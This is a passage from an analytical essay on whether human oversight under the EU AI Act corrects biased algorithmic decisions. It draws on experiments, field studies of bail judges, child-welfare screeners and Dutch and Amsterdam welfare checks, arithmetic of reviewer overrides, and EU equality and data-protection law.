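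Bias is easiest to see when a model uses gender openly. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), compared this direct bias with bias that works through a proxy, a feature correlated with a protected characteristic. Explanations helped participants recognise direct bias but not proxy bias. With both kinds, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions. When the bias worked through a proxy, telling participants about the bias and the correlation behind it improved both their recognition of unfairness and the fairness of their decisions.

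In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes when the explanation highlighted words that were clearly about gender. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they relied on the AI in ways that reinforced its stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

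A career break looks relevant to the job. These results suggest that the recruiter may become more comfortable with a low score if the invented firm's tool gives "three-year career break" as the reason. A note that 46% of the women and 10% of the men in the pool have a career break would probably be more useful. The software company could add this note cheaply if the firm held data on applicants' sex.

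Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which evaluators relied less on a gender-biased AI only if they were aware of gender stereotypes in society. However, Walter's experiment showed that recognising biased advice does not guarantee better decisions.

### Reviewers in Dutch and Polish public offices

In the Dutch childcare benefits case, an algorithm selected high-risk applications and tax authority staff checked them by hand, sometimes after asking the family for more information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no information about why the system had given an application a high risk score. They knew that a family was under suspicion, but not that nationality had contributed to it.

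The human check did not stop the discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that, according to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some went bankrupt.

The case shows that review can fail completely when reviewers cannot see the basis for a score. It is weaker evidence of what better-informed staff would have done. Given the authority's criticism of the investigations themselves, explaining the scores to staff might not have been enough.

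Staff at Polish job centres could overrule the algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reports that staff did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A low override rate does not prove that oversight failed, because most of the categories may have been reasonable. But given the working conditions that the EDPS described, this is unlikely to explain the whole figure. In the JRC's experiment, by contrast, professionals went against the AI's strongest recommendations nearly half the time, but they had nobody waiting to be seen and no manager to answer to. Experiments may therefore make reviewers look more independent than they are at work.

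### Two people checking a face

Research on face matching suggests that the Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification helps less than it seems to.

People are bad at judging whether two pictures of a stranger show the same person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had passport officers compare photographs with people in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In further tests, they did no better than students, and officers with more experience did no better than those with less, although some officers were very accurate.

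Checking a computer's suggestions is harder still, because the software picks out faces that look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues found that participants made errors more than half the time when they had to find an adult's face in a list of lookalikes. Passport officers who used such software daily were again no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

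If two officers each accept 14% of false matches, they would both accept about 2% if their errors were independent, but close to 14% if the same lookalikes fooled them both. Their errors are likely to overlap when software has already selected the most confusing faces. They may also overlap if both officers belong to the same ethnic group, because people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from other groups. A second check could then give the least protection to the people most at risk of a wrongful match.

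*Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that seeing an earlier decision on whether two faces matched changed how readily volunteers called them a match (a change in response bias, in signal detection terms). It did not make the volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. It made no difference whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a person.

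To make its two checks more useful, a stadium could test its staff and assign the most accurate ones. It could also hide the first checker's answer from the second, and mix in some pairs that the software had not flagged so that checkers would not expect a match. Article 14(5) requires separate verification by competent people but does not mention these measures.

### The experiment that is missing

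The evidence shows that the power to override a biased tool is not a reliable safeguard by itself. The professionals in the JRC's study had that power and a warning, but the biased AI still affected whom they chose. People clearly do not simply obey machines, either. Nobody has established how often experienced recruiters, with enough time and suitable information, would catch a bias that works through something like career breaks.

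The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", including fairness. A software company could test for this with recruiters from many of its customers, using past or invented applications so that no real applicant suffers. It would need an independent measure of ability, such as a work test that examiners marked without knowing who had taken it. The company would then lower the tool's scores for some applicants with career breaks and randomly assign recruiters to one of four groups:

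- recruiters with no tool;
- recruiters with an unaltered tool;
- recruiters with the biased tool and its ordinary screen;
- recruiters with the biased tool, selection rates by sex, a note on who tends to have career breaks, and more time.

The researchers would compare each group's shortlists with the list the tool would have produced alone. They would also count the unfair scores that recruiters corrected and the fair ones they wrongly changed. If recruiters with the ordinary screen produced much fairer shortlists than the biased tool, supporters would have the evidence they currently lack. If only the group with extra time and information did so, that would support the view that oversight works when firms design it well. If neither group did, firms would do better to spend the money on fixing the tool.

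The trial should last for weeks, with a normal workload, because how carefully recruiters review applications in a one-hour session is a poor guide to how carefully they review the 150th. To distinguish a group that catches 60% of unfair scores from one that catches 50%, researchers would need about 385 altered scores per group, or ten for each of 39 recruiters. They would need more if some recruiters are consistently better than others. A single employer with one trainee scheme could not run a trial this large, but a vendor with a few hundred customers could.

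## What overrides do to gaps between groups

Until somebody runs such a trial, arithmetic can show how a recruiter's overrides would change the gap between men and women. An override can help or harm an applicant, so overrides can narrow or widen the gap, depending on whose recommendations the recruiter reverses.

### How a gap survives review

Suppose a tool recommends a share *p* of a group for interview. A reviewer reverses a share *a* of these favourable recommendations and a share *b* of the unfavourable ones. The group keeps p(1 − a) and gains b(1 − p), so the share who end up with an interview is:

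p(1 − a) + b(1 − p) = b + p(1 − a − b)

If the reviewer has the same *a* and *b* for men and women, subtracting one share from the other cancels out the *b* at the front. The final selection-rate gap is then the tool's gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). The table shows 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends | 300 | 200 |
| Reviewer removes 10% of these | −30 | −20 |
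| Reviewer adds 5% of the others | +35 | +40 |
| Final interviews | 305 (30.5%) | 220 (22%) |

The reviewer has changed 125 decisions, and the gap has fallen from 10 percentage points to 8.5. To halve the gap this way, *a* and *b* would have to add up to 50%, and with that many overrides the tool might not be worth having.

The trainee scheme has a fixed number of interview places, so the recruiter must remove one applicant for each one they add. If the recruiter swapped six of the 48 shortlisted applicants for six others without regard to sex, the 12-point gap between men and women would shrink to about 10 points on average.

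Overrides can also create a gap where the tool had none. Suppose the tool recommends 30% of men and 30% of women. The reviewer again removes 10% of the recommended men and adds 5% of the other men, but removes 20% of the recommended women and adds only 3% of the other women. The final rates are 30.5% for men and 26.1% for women. Of the 4.4-point gap, 3 points come from removing more women and 1.4 from adding fewer.

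A gap caused by overrides would be hard to spot from individual cases. The reviewer agrees with the tool about 93% of the time, and each override may have a sensible reason. An auditor who tested only the software would find equal selection rates.

### When the reviewer can recognise a mistake

A reviewer can narrow a gap without looking at anyone's sex if the tool wrongly rejects more people in one group and the reviewer can tell which rejections are wrong.

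The tool in the earlier example recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women. Suppose it wrongly rejected 50 of the other 700 men and 150 of the other 800 women, perhaps because it penalised career breaks. The reviewer leaves the recommendations alone, reverses 60% of the wrongful rejections and mistakenly reverses 2% of the correct ones. That adds 43 men and 103 women. The final shares are 34.3% of men and 30.3% of women, so the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 4.

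A reviewer who made the same 146 additions at random would leave a gap of 9 points. The difference comes from sensitivity, the ability to tell unfair outputs from fair ones. If *h* is the share of wrongful rejections that the reviewer reverses, *f* the share of correct ones, and *w* the share of a group's rejections that are wrongful, then:

b = f + w(h − f)

When *h* equals *f*, the reviewer cannot tell correct rejections from wrongful ones, and *b* is the same for both groups even if the tool wrongly rejected more of one group. The more *h* exceeds *f*, the more the overrides go to the group with more wrongful rejections.

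The reviewer must also be able to recognise mistakes in both groups. If the recruiter caught 60% of the wrongly rejected men but only 20% of the wrongly rejected women, the recruiter would add 43 people from each group, and the gap would stay at 10 points. This could happen to a well-meaning recruiter who finds it easier to see promise in a conventional career.

Even good review would not close every gap. If women in the applicant pool really had less experience relevant to the job, the hiring tool's rejections might be correct by the firm's standard, and a recruiter who applied that standard perfectly would leave much of the gap in place.

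### Hiding a characteristic from the model

Hiding applicants' sex from a model can increase bias when a biased person makes the final decision, as *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows. Many firms would try to prevent bias this way.

In one mathematical model, a decision-maker estimates how well people will perform and starts out believing that the difference between two groups is larger than it is. A machine then supplies the average past performance of similar people, calculated either across both groups together or for each group separately.

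Suppose the recruiter believes that men score 10 points higher on a work test than women with similar CVs, and the true difference is 2 points. An average pooled across men and women shows only how well such applicants do in general. The recruiter may adjust every estimate up or down, but has no reason to change the 10-point difference. Separate averages for men and women show the 2-point difference. If the recruiter gives them three times as much weight as the belief, the difference the recruiter expects falls to (10 + 3 × 2) / 4, which is 4 points.

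| Information given to the model | Difference if the machine decides | Difference if the recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sex hidden | 0 | 10 |
| Sex included | 2 | 4 |

The model that cannot see sex produces the larger disparity once the recruiter decides, even though it looks fairer when judged alone. Gillis and colleagues prove that this reversal holds more generally when there is enough data and the decision-maker overestimates the gap between groups. Including the characteristic then also makes the recruiter's decisions more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment disappears.

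The result holds only if the decision-maker knows which group each applicant belongs to, wants to be accurate and is willing to learn from data. A manager who prefers to work with men would not decide differently after seeing better figures. If the firm hid sex from the recruiter as well as from the model, the mistaken belief would also have less effect, though names and membership of women's sports clubs might still reveal an applicant's sex.

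Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. For some participants, this average included both men and women, and for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender. Women had done slightly better overall. With combined averages, participants guessed that men had done better. With gender-specific averages, the difference between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

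The preliminary results only partly support the theory. Participants who saw combined averages rated men and women with the same mix of age and education about equally. Gender-specific averages then led them to rate women higher, which made their guesses more accurate but widened the gap between similar men and women. Participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to test scores, rather than believing that women were worse at maths.

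The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment found the same pattern for nationality but not for gender. A software company therefore cannot assume that hiding candidates' sex will make hiring fairer or less fair, and would have to test its software with recruiters both with sex shown and with it hidden. Whether the law allows the company to show recruiters separate figures for men and women is a separate question.

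### Judges with risk scores

Field studies of overrides may compare people who have a tool with people who don't, which shows what the tool adds. They may also compare the decisions people make with a tool to those the tool would have made alone, which shows what the people add. The case for human oversight depends on this second comparison, which is harder to make. Agencies rarely let a risk score decide alone, so researchers usually have to simulate the decisions it would have made.

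Much of the evidence comes from American courts. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Kentucky has used formal risk assessments before trial since 1976. Between March 2011 and July 2013, a defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and one with 14 as high risk, although the two might differ very little.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which Kentucky's bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame if a released defendant commits a crime when they followed a recommendation.

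In earlier work on Kentucky, Albright also found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. In the formula, *a* is higher for Black defendants, as it was for women in the earlier example. This difference widens the gap between the groups, but it does not prove prejudice, because some judges may have had reasons that the score did not capture.

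The two findings may be connected. If an override exposes a judge to blame, the judge will probably save overrides for defendants who seem especially risky, and stereotypes can influence who seems risky. A recruiter who fears criticism for a bad hire might similarly second-guess the tool only for applicants who don't seem like safe choices.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores changed sentencing in Virginia, but that judges departed from the associated recommendations in systematic ways, as if they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety, and incarceration did not fall.

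In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores affected racial disparities across the state, although sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants in the courts that seemed to use the scores most. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The biggest effect would have been on defendants under 23, who would have been locked up more often relative to older ones, while racial gaps might have widened a little.

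Judges' overrides shielded young defendants from a tool that treated youth as a sign of risk. If fairness means similar incarceration rates for younger and older defendants, the overrides helped. But young defendants were in fact more likely to reoffend, so this leniency also partly explains why the scores did not reduce reoffending. Whether the overrides were a success or a failure depends on how much a defendant's age should count.

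### Child-welfare screeners

The best field evidence for human oversight comes from American child protection. Agencies receive reports of possible abuse or neglect, and screeners decide which families to investigate. An investigation can burden an innocent family or save a child, so being left alone is not always the favourable outcome.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare screeners see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares four years of their decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also describes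 the workers as reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistaken decisions.

The county later sent the researchers an updated dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeats the calculations with it and reaches the same main conclusions.

The smaller gap does not prove that the workers corrected mistakes. Frequent overrides reduce the effect of a tool's bias even when they are random. By the formula, the workers could have cut the gap from 20 points to 9 without any insight into individual families, if *a* and *b* had added up to 55%.

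Other evidence suggests that the workers did more than this. In interviews, they described looking at the whole situation and adjusting for the tool's limitations. In *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a technical fault that made the same county's tool display some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval, which suggests they could tell some wrong scores from correct ones.

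A randomised trial in a large Colorado county gives stronger evidence about the tool's value. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) followed 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to place the child in foster care within two years. The model did not use race, ethnicity or disability. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency, and its inputs did not include the new allegation.

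Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. The researchers then used hospital records to see what happened to the children:

- Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when workers had access to the tool, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.
- Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant at the usual thresholds.
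- Without the tool, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less, and the researchers could not detect an offsetting rise in harm.

Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, so the result for them needs to be replicated elsewhere. It is still notable because in this case the tool corrected people's judgments. The score may have led the teams to question their suspicion of families whose records gave little cause for concern.

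Grimon and Mills also estimated statistically how the tool would have performed without the workers, because leaving decisions to the algorithm was neither legal nor practical. By these estimates, workers with the tool probably did better than the tool alone would have, both in protecting children and in avoiding unequal surveillance. The workers' judgement seems to have spared Hispanic and low-income families the extra investigations that the scores would have triggered.

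In Colorado, people and software made different mistakes, and each offset some of the other's, which is what supporters of oversight hope for. The trial does not closely match the Act's emphasis on interpretable output, because workers knew what information the model used but got no explanation of individual scores.

### The Dutch student-finance checks

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, is a much less encouraging example. It paid larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and from 2012 to 2023 it used a simple risk profile to find students who might have given a false address. According to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, the profile scored more than 350,000 students by type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the resulting lists, much as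 a recruiter picks applicants from a ranking.

The profile did not include migration background, but it gave higher scores to vocational students and those living near their parents, and both groups included more students with a non-European background. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an audit by the non-profit Algorithm Audit, used data from the national statistics office to measure each step separately. The table shows how many times as likely each outcome was for students with a non-European background as for students of Dutch origin.

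| Outcome | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile labels the student high-risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Staff select the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff select the student, among those labelled high-risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Staff select the student, among those labelled low-risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

In 2014 the manual step tripled the disparity. Staff selected about 12% of the high-risk students with a non-European background and about 2% of the other high-risk students. In 2019 the profile labelled the two groups high-risk at similar rates, yet staff still selected students with a non-European background far more often. (The years are not strictly comparable, because most university students had lost the grant by 2019.)

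Whether the manual step seems to narrow the gap between groups depends on the measure. In 2014, about 28% of students with a non-European background got a high-risk label, against 14% of those of Dutch origin. Staff then selected about 3.2% and 0.5% of all students in the two groups. The gap fell from 14 percentage points to less than 3 because the agency visited only one student in 88, but the ratio between the two rates rose from 2 to about 6. A report that gave only the gap in points would have made the manual step look very successful.

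Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and did not investigate why the disparity grew. Work instructions may be part of the reason. For instance, they excluded student houses from home visits and told staff to consider whether the student was registered with relatives and how many people lived at the address. These rules sound neutral but could direct visits towards families with a migration background. If so, officials would have made the disparity worse by following them.

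It is unclear whether the officials were simply good at finding misuse. In 2014, visits led to a finding of misuse for about 60% of the students with a non-European background and 17% of the others, which on its face suggests that staff were not choosing the first group on weaker evidence. But the same agency decided what counted as misuse, and Algorithm Audit could not check whether the visits were biased. The random sample was also too small to show how common misuse was in each group. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

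Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination. Holstege and colleagues put the planned compensation at €61 million. Officials had chosen every case by hand for over a decade before the disparity became known.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder to build a fair system. Its Smart Check model used 15 pieces of information to predict which welfare applications deserved further investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results in unusual detail because the city ran tests for the journalists and shared the totals.

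The city measured bias by the share of each group that the system wrongly flagged. It tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. That version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. In the existing process, caseworkers chose whom to investigate. They wrongly selected women more often than men, but seemed to select people with a foreign nationality slightly less often than people with only a Dutch one.

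Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. Engineers then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which removed most of the difference by nationality in tests.

The improvement did not last. In a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problem cases at a noticeably higher rate. The city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the system was no more effective than the caseworkers.

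Human oversight was extensive on paper. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, after an application was flagged, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

These steps may well have protected people from wrongly losing benefits. But an investigator can ask for bank statements or visit someone's home, so a wrong flag can do harm even if the final decision is right. Only the first employee could prevent that harm. The published bias figures are based on the model's flags, so they do not show whether this employee removed more wrong flags for some groups than for others.

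The pilot also provides no way to tell whether caseworkers were fairer with the tool than without it, because the model screened every application and left no cases chosen in the old way for comparison. A city could avoid this problem by sending a random share of applications through the old process.

City staff decided which applications had deserved investigation, and therefore which had been wrongly flagged. The city admitted that these labels were open to interpretation. If staff were quicker to find fault with one group's paperwork, fewer flags in that group would count as mistakes, and the model would look fairer to that group than it was.

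### What the helpful overrides had in common

Where overrides narrowed a gap, reviewers usually had relevant information that the tool lacked. The Colorado teams had read the new allegation, which the model could not use. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, describes similar information in advisers' notes, which recorded that one student had no permanent home and that another lacked books. The study shows how much a risk score can miss, but not how the advisers' knowledge affected gaps between groups.

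However, extra information helps only if it lets reviewers tell the tool's mistakes from its correct results. A letter that explains a career break probably does this, but an impression that an applicant would "fit in" probably does not. DUO's officials also had information that the risk profile lacked, including how many people lived at an address, and the disparity still grew.

How people work together may matter too. Grimon and Mills found that access to the tool improved equity more in larger teams. Members of a team have to give each other reasons, which may make it harder to act on a vague suspicion. Telling reviewers how the tool treats different groups may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an evaluation of parole decision-making, supports this, though earlier research on ordinary explanations was much less positive.

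The invented firm could monitor its recruiter by calculating *a* and *b* separately for men and women. It would need a record of each recommendation, final decision and applicant's sex. If *a* were 20% for women and 10% for men, the firm would know that the recruiter was removing women from the shortlist at twice the rate of men, whatever reasons the recruiter gave.

Such figures take time to become reliable. The firm would need about 200 favourable recommendations for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 20%. The tool shortlists only 18 women per round, so reaching 200 would take about 11 rounds. A large employer could collect that many within a year.

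Even then, the rates would not show whether the overrides were right. A higher *b* for women could mean that the recruiter was correcting the tool's mistakes or favouring women. To find out, the firm would have to reread a sample of the overrides, ideally without knowing the applicants' sex. If the recruiter was adding women because they were women, the firm would also have a legal problem.

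## Whether an overseer may lawfully correct for bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the recruiter be able to override a biased tool, but equality law forbids the firm from choosing applicants because of their sex. If the recruiter invites more women to make up for the tool's bias, the same decision may both use that override power and break equality law.

### Patterns that no single application shows

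In the trainee scheme, the tool rejects 82 women and 70 men, and each rejection may look reasonable by itself. The disadvantage appears only when someone compares selection rates, but a recruiter usually reviews one application at a time.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the roles people play around AI systems, defines a human overseer as someone prepared and well placed to monitor a system and to step in when necessary. Such a person need not take part in every decision, so an analyst who compares shortlists over several hiring rounds could qualify. By the same definition, a recruiter who clicks "approve" 200 times without thinking is not an overseer. On this view, the single-case problem comes from how the firm divides the work, and the Act leaves the firm free to divide it differently.

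Gaube and colleagues work through the example of an AI that evaluates recorded job interviews and may discriminate against people whose first language is not English. Overseers in this example must check both whether the evaluation suits each applicant and whether the system works properly for whole groups. They warn that overseers may miss problems when there are many applicants and little time.

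It is less clear whether the Act requires anyone to calculate group totals. The argument that it does starts from Article 14(2), under which one purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to fundamental rights. Nobody can reduce the risk of indirect discrimination without knowing how groups fare. Article 14(4)(a) also requires that overseers be able to monitor the tool for anomalies and unexpected performance. Under Article 26, the firm must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights. A firm that never calculates group totals will rarely have such a reason, so if the Act doesn't require the totals, firms have an incentive not to calculate them.

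On the other side, EU lawmakers can require group figures explicitly when they want them. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 obliges larger employers to report the pay gap between women and men. Article 21 of the European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of men and women at work, is much weaker, requiring member states only to encourage employers to provide information such as the proportions of men and women at different levels. The AI Act does call for the provider to give performance figures for specific groups in its technical documentation and, "when appropriate", in the instructions for use. But these figures describe the tool, not a particular firm's shortlists. The word "unexpected" also creates a difficulty, because a gap that the provider had found and disclosed would no longer be unexpected.

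The argument for a duty is stronger against the software company than against the firm. The company has to make effective oversight possible, so its tool should probably be able to report selection rates by sex if the firm supplies the data. Article 26 is harder to read as obliging the firm to run that report. Still, a firm that had the report and never opened it would struggle to show that it had monitored the tool.

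*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14(4) into a list of questions for companies. One is whether overseers know what risks automation bias poses to the people affected, including illegal discrimination. A recruiter could know all about the risk of discrimination and still lack the figures needed to tell whether it had happened.

### Article 4a and sensitive data

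The firm can use applicants' sex and age for monitoring under the GDPR's ordinary rules, because neither is among the regulation's special categories of personal data. Those categories do include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, and health data covers most information about disability. The GDPR prohibits using data in these categories unless an exception applies. Guessing applicants' ethnic origin from their surnames would probably not avoid the prohibition, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal a sensitive trait indirectly can also fall under it.

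Article 4a of the AI Act is meant to provide an exception. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, inserted it and deleted Article 10(5), which had covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(1) lets these providers "exceptionally" process special categories of data, as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10. They must meet six conditions:

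- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, protect the data.
- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
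- The provider's records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Article 4a(2) gives a separate permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the invented firm, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. But it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. The software company already has that obligation under Article 10. The firm may lawfully check whether its shortlists disadvantage an ethnic group, but it does not have to unless a court reads a similar duty into Article 26.

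Deman, writing about the old Article 10(5), argued that the Act provided no legal basis for using sensitive data, so a provider would have to find one in the GDPR. A recital of the 2026 amendment contradicts this, describing the provision as a legal basis and linking it to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. Recitals are not binding, but this one makes the lawmakers' intention fairly plain. Companies must still follow the rest of the GDPR. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare before their own duties begin.

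The ban on access by other parties causes the most practical trouble, because the software company has the model but the firm has the applicants. If the firm collects data on ethnic origin, it cannot send the data to the company for testing. A strict reading might also stop the firm from entering it into a tool that the company hosts and can access. The company also cannot pool such records from its customers. It is unclear whether "other parties" includes an outside auditor who works on the firm's instructions. A partial solution is for each firm to do its own counting and share only totals, as long as the groups are too large for anyone to identify an individual.

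The firm may not need identifiable data to measure a gap. It could give an anonymous questionnaire to all 200 applicants and another to the 48 people it interviews, then compare the results. If that worked, the first condition would rule out anything more intrusive. But to find out whether the tool or the recruiter had caused the gap, the firm would have to link each applicant's ethnic origin to the tool's recommendation and the final decision.

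Deman also points out that monitoring for bias has no clear end, which makes it difficult to say when a company has "corrected" the bias and must delete the data. The company could keep anonymous totals from each round and delete the individual records. It could then follow the trend over the years, but could no longer reread the overrides that affected a particular group.

The recruiter does not need to see these sensitive data. An analyst can do the counting and tell the recruiter that the tool seems to misjudge, say, foreign qualifications. This protects applicants' privacy and makes the recruiter less likely to decide based on ethnic origin. Sex is harder to hide because it is often obvious from an application.

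### The limits on favouring women

Suppose the analyst finds the 12-point gap between men and women, and the recruiter closes it by inviting six more women because they are women. Six men lose their places, and this appears to be direct discrimination against them. Article 2 of Directive 2006/54/EC also counts an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, so a manager who told the recruiter to "find six more women" might breach the directive.

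The obvious defence is positive action, measures that favour a disadvantaged group. Article 3 of the directive lets member states adopt such measures, but does not itself authorise employers to do so. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that only some national laws cover private employers. EU law also limits what national laws can allow, and three judgments of the Court of Justice define most of those limits.

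In *Kalanke v Bremen* (1995), Eckhard Kalanke and Heike Glißmann both wanted to become a section manager in Bremen's parks department. A conciliation board found them equally qualified. A state law gave Glißmann priority because women made up less than half of the staff at that level. The Court held that this automatic preference was discrimination on grounds of sex. Giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond promoting equal opportunities and imposed a result.

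Two years later, the Court accepted a similar rule in *Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). The authorities planned to promote an equally qualified woman over Hellmut Marschall, a teacher. But their rule had a saving clause, an exception for cases where reasons specific to an individual man tilted the balance in his favour. The Court reasoned that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances, because employers may, for example, fear that women will interrupt their careers more often. It allowed the preference if every male candidate received an objective assessment of his individual circumstances, using criteria that did not discriminate against women.

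*Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Göteborg. A Swedish regulation required universities to prefer a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man, unless the difference between them was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The rector appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, although most of the selection board thought Leif Anderson was considerably better qualified. The Court rejected the rule. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court of Justice Case C-407/98* (2000), states that women may not receive automatic preference if their qualifications, "assessed objectively", are not equal to the men's. The Court allowed a preference between candidates of substantially equivalent merit if each was assessed objectively.

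The recruiter's six extra invitations would probably fail these tests. The defence is available only if national law allows private employers to take positive action. Even then, the recruiter would have to show, despite the tool's bias, that women were under-represented in the job, that the six women were about as good as the six men they replaced, and that somebody had considered each man's circumstances.

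The Court may be more lenient about preferences in interviews than in hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule for public employers in the German state of Hesse that guaranteed interviews to qualified women where women were under-represented. It reasoned that an interview gives women an additional opportunity without deciding who gets the job. An employer covered by such a rule might be able to invite 24 qualified men and 24 qualified women to interview. The invented firm could not rely on *Badeck* alone, because the Court was reviewing a state law rather than a policy an employer had chosen itself.

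These judgments make human review more important. A tool that automatically moves women up the ranking resembles the rule in *Kalanke*. If a recruiter then considers each man's circumstances and can restore his place, the arrangement looks more like the one in *Marschall*. Weerts and colleagues add that such oversight would have to be effective. A recruiter who approves the adjusted ranking without reading the applications would give the men only a formal safeguard.

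Algorithmic scores also make it hard to tell who is equally qualified. Weerts and colleagues ask whether hiring a woman who scored 0.90 over a man who scored 0.92 would count as positive action. They suggest that an employer might treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and use sex only to break ties, with individual review. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that the scores measure merit. If the tool had lowered the woman's score to 0.90 only because of a career break, she might be the better candidate rather than an equally qualified one.

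### Correcting a score or adjusting for a group

The recruiter can avoid most of these limits by correcting the tool's mistake wherever it occurs. Suppose the tool takes ten points off every applicant with a career break, and breaks have nothing to do with ability. In the trainee scheme, 46 women and 10 men have had a break, so women lose 4.6 points on average. The recruiter could remove the penalty for everyone, or give every woman 4.6 extra points. Both methods would restore the women's average, but they affect individuals very differently, as the table shows.

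| Applicants | Error in the tool's score | Error after removing the penalty for everyone | Error after giving every woman 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 women with a break | −10 | 0 | −5.4 |
| 54 women without a break | 0 | 0 | +4.6 |
| 10 men with a break | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 men without a break | 0 | 0 | 0 |

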